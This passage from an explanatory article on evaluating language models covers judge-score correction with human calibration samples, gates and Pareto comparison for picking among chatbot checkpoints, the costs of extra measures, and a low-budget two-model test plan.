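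| Judge's agreement with people | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 4.0 points | 3.3 points | 219 |
| 74% | 3.7 points | 3.1 points | 242 |
| 88% | 2.5 points | 2.4 points | 418 |

The first row is realistic for open-ended requests. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. A judge with that level of agreement would add the equivalent of only 19 labels here, even after grading 2,000 extra prompts.

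The same method works for differences between two models' scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when unlabelled prompts far outnumber labelled ones, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.5 would save about 25% of the labels, and one of 0.8 about 64%. Human and automatic scores don't need the same scale, because λ adjusts for it. A reward model can therefore replace the judge, as long as both language models answer the same prompts.

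The correction depends on how the researcher chooses the calibration sample. People should label a random subset of the answers, not the ones that look most interesting. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier preferences, although some newer methods relax this assumption. The correction also relies on the human labels being right, so raters need to know the facts or be able to check them.

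### A calibration sample for each model

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a judge's errors can be measured once and the same correction used for every model. The test used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so the true accuracies were available for comparison. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

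| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the estimated gap between the two models less accurate. It divides the gap between their judged scores by Youden's J. J is the share of right answers that the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers that it rejects, minus 1, so a perfect judge has a J of 1 and one that guesses has a J of 0. The correction assumes that the judge is equally good on both models, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using 0.38 for both changed the gap from −12.7 to about −33.

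Separate samples gave the right direction, but the interval still did not contain the true value. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and making a weaker claim when J is low, instead of looking for an estimator that gives a clearer result.

The shared correction also failed in mathematics, where the judge's J did not differ clearly between the models. The true difference was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. With a separate correction for each model, the estimate was −0.9 points and the interval included the true difference. The experiment covers two small models and answers that are either right or wrong, but it is a good reason to label some answers from every model in a comparison, especially when the models perform similarly.

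### Choosing among three checkpoints

Suppose the appliance maker has three checkpoints of its new chatbot. Before testing them, it sets two gates that a checkpoint must pass. The 95% interval for the share of answers with no serious false statement must lie entirely above 90%, and the upper limit on the rate of dangerous help must be no more than 0.5%. Among the checkpoints that pass, it will choose the one that fixes the most faults. The results below are invented.

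| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward score | 1.10 | 1.45 | 1.80 |
| No serious false statement (400 answers each) | 96% | 94% | 86% |
| 95% interval | 94% to 98% | 91% to 96% | 82% to 89% |
| Dangerous requests answered (600 each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faults fixed (500 customers each) | 62% | 70% | 76% |

C has the highest reward score but fails the factuality gate because its whole interval is below 90%. B passes both gates and fixes more faults than A. The difference is 8 points with a standard error of about 3, so the company chooses B.

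C also fixed the most faults, so someone at the company will probably suggest lowering the gate to 80%. That could be reasonable if the false statements turn out to be minor, but changing the gate after seeing the results would make it depend on which checkpoint people already wanted. It would be better to state and explain the new standard, then test C again on new prompts.

### Gates, weighted sums and Pareto comparison

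A weighted sum combines the measures into one number. With a weight w on factuality and the rest on faults fixed, the total for each checkpoint is

total = w · (share with no serious false statement) + (1 − w) · (share of faults fixed)

C has the highest total when w is below about 0.43, B when it is between 0.43 and 0.80, and A when it is above 0.80. The test results don't determine which weight is right. A weighted sum is useful when people agree on the exchange rate between the measures, such as the cost of a repair visit against the cost of a refund. Otherwise, the researcher should show how the choice changes with the weights.

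Pareto comparison avoids weights. It rejects an option only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It would reject a fourth checkpoint with 93% on factuality and 65% on faults fixed, because B beats it on both. But none of A, B and C beats another on both measures, so the method keeps all three. It also becomes less decisive as measures are added. If two models are equally likely to lead on each measure, and the measures are independent, one model beats the other on every measure half the time when there are two measures, but only about 3% of the time when there are six.

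Gates enforce limits well but don't distinguish between the models that pass. A model that scores 91% on factuality passes just as one that scores 99% does, and a tiny difference near the limit can decide the result. The three methods work best together. The researcher applies gates to the harms that no benefit can justify, removes any option that is worse than another on every remaining measure, and then makes the final choice using one main measure or a stated set of weights.

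Li and colleagues' statistical model combines right-or-wrong results with reward scores, and it also depends on weights that the researchers set for each source. When they replaced one reward model with another, the combined rankings of 18 language models stayed similar, with correlations of 0.96 for coding, 0.99 for mathematics and 0.84 for specialist knowledge. This stability came largely from the right-or-wrong questions. With the weaker reward model, the combined rankings correlated at 0.96 or higher with rankings based on those questions alone. A combined score can therefore look robust because one part has little influence, which is another reason to publish the separate results.

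### What the extra measures cost

Human labels are the most obvious cost. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per biography, and annotating 505 biographies cost about $2,000. At those rates, checking 400 answers from each of three checkpoints would take about 180 hours and $4,750, and experts in medicine or law would charge more.

More measures also produce more false findings. If two models are equally good and a researcher compares them on ten independent measures at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one measure shows a significant difference. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids this. The researcher can report the other measures as exploratory or use a stricter level for them, such as 0.5% each for ten measures.

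Requiring a model to pass every gate makes an unacceptable model less likely to pass by luck, but it also makes an acceptable model more likely to fail. If an acceptable model has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent gates, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. Larger samples reduce this risk, as does limiting gates to serious harms. Testing many checkpoints raises the chance that an unacceptable one passes by luck. If 20 unacceptable checkpoints each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, so the chosen checkpoint needs a final test on new prompts.

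Finally, any measure can become a target. After developers have adjusted the training in response to rubric scores for a few rounds, those scores are no longer independent evidence, even if the rubric was never part of the training reward. Developers can delay this by keeping some prompts private, replacing others regularly, and reserving one measure for the final decision. Tian and colleagues' human fact-check was such a reserved measure. Its counts were more convincing evidence than the FActScore results because the model had been trained against FActScore.

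### A version for a small research budget

A researcher with one week and no money for experts can still run a useful test by comparing only two models and making a narrower claim. The following plan needs 150 human comparisons and some careful reading.

1. Collect 150 ordinary prompts that neither model trained on. Have people compare the two models' answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which.
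2. Ask both models 100 short factual questions from the same subject, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess.
3. Write 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and read both models' answers to all of them.
4. Record the average length of the answers and look through the longest and shortest.

With 150 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the test can detect a win rate of about 58% or more but will often miss smaller advantages. For human ratings on a small sample, a permutation test is safer than a normal approximation. It randomly swaps the two models' labels within prompts many times and counts how often the swapped data give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Gao, Sicilia and Shi provide a version that also uses automatic scores, but it requires stronger assumptions about the symmetry of the score differences.

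The researcher can run a reward model on the same answers at almost no cost. If its score differences correlate well with the human choices, using it to score answers to a few thousand more prompts will make the estimate more precise. If the correlation is only 0.3, the reward model would reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about 9%, and the researcher may as well report the human result alone.

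Choosing informative questions can save more. Li and colleagues found that the most informative 10% of their test items ranked 18 models much as the full set did, with a correlation of at least 0.95 in coding, mathematics and specialist knowledge. They needed all the models' results to identify those items, so a small team would have to borrow such a list or drop questions that both models always get right in a pilot. This shortcut suits rankings but not safety tests, where a new model may fail a question that every earlier model handled well.

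A model that fails on none of 50 harmful requests could still have a failure rate of 6%, and the plan doesn't include having anyone follow the model's advice to see whether it works. The report should therefore claim only what the tests cover. For example, it might say that people preferred the tuned model's answers in 94 of 150 blind comparisons (63%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 70%), that the tuned model got 12 of 100 factual questions wrong and the starting model got 11 wrong, and that neither model helped with any of 50 harmful requests.
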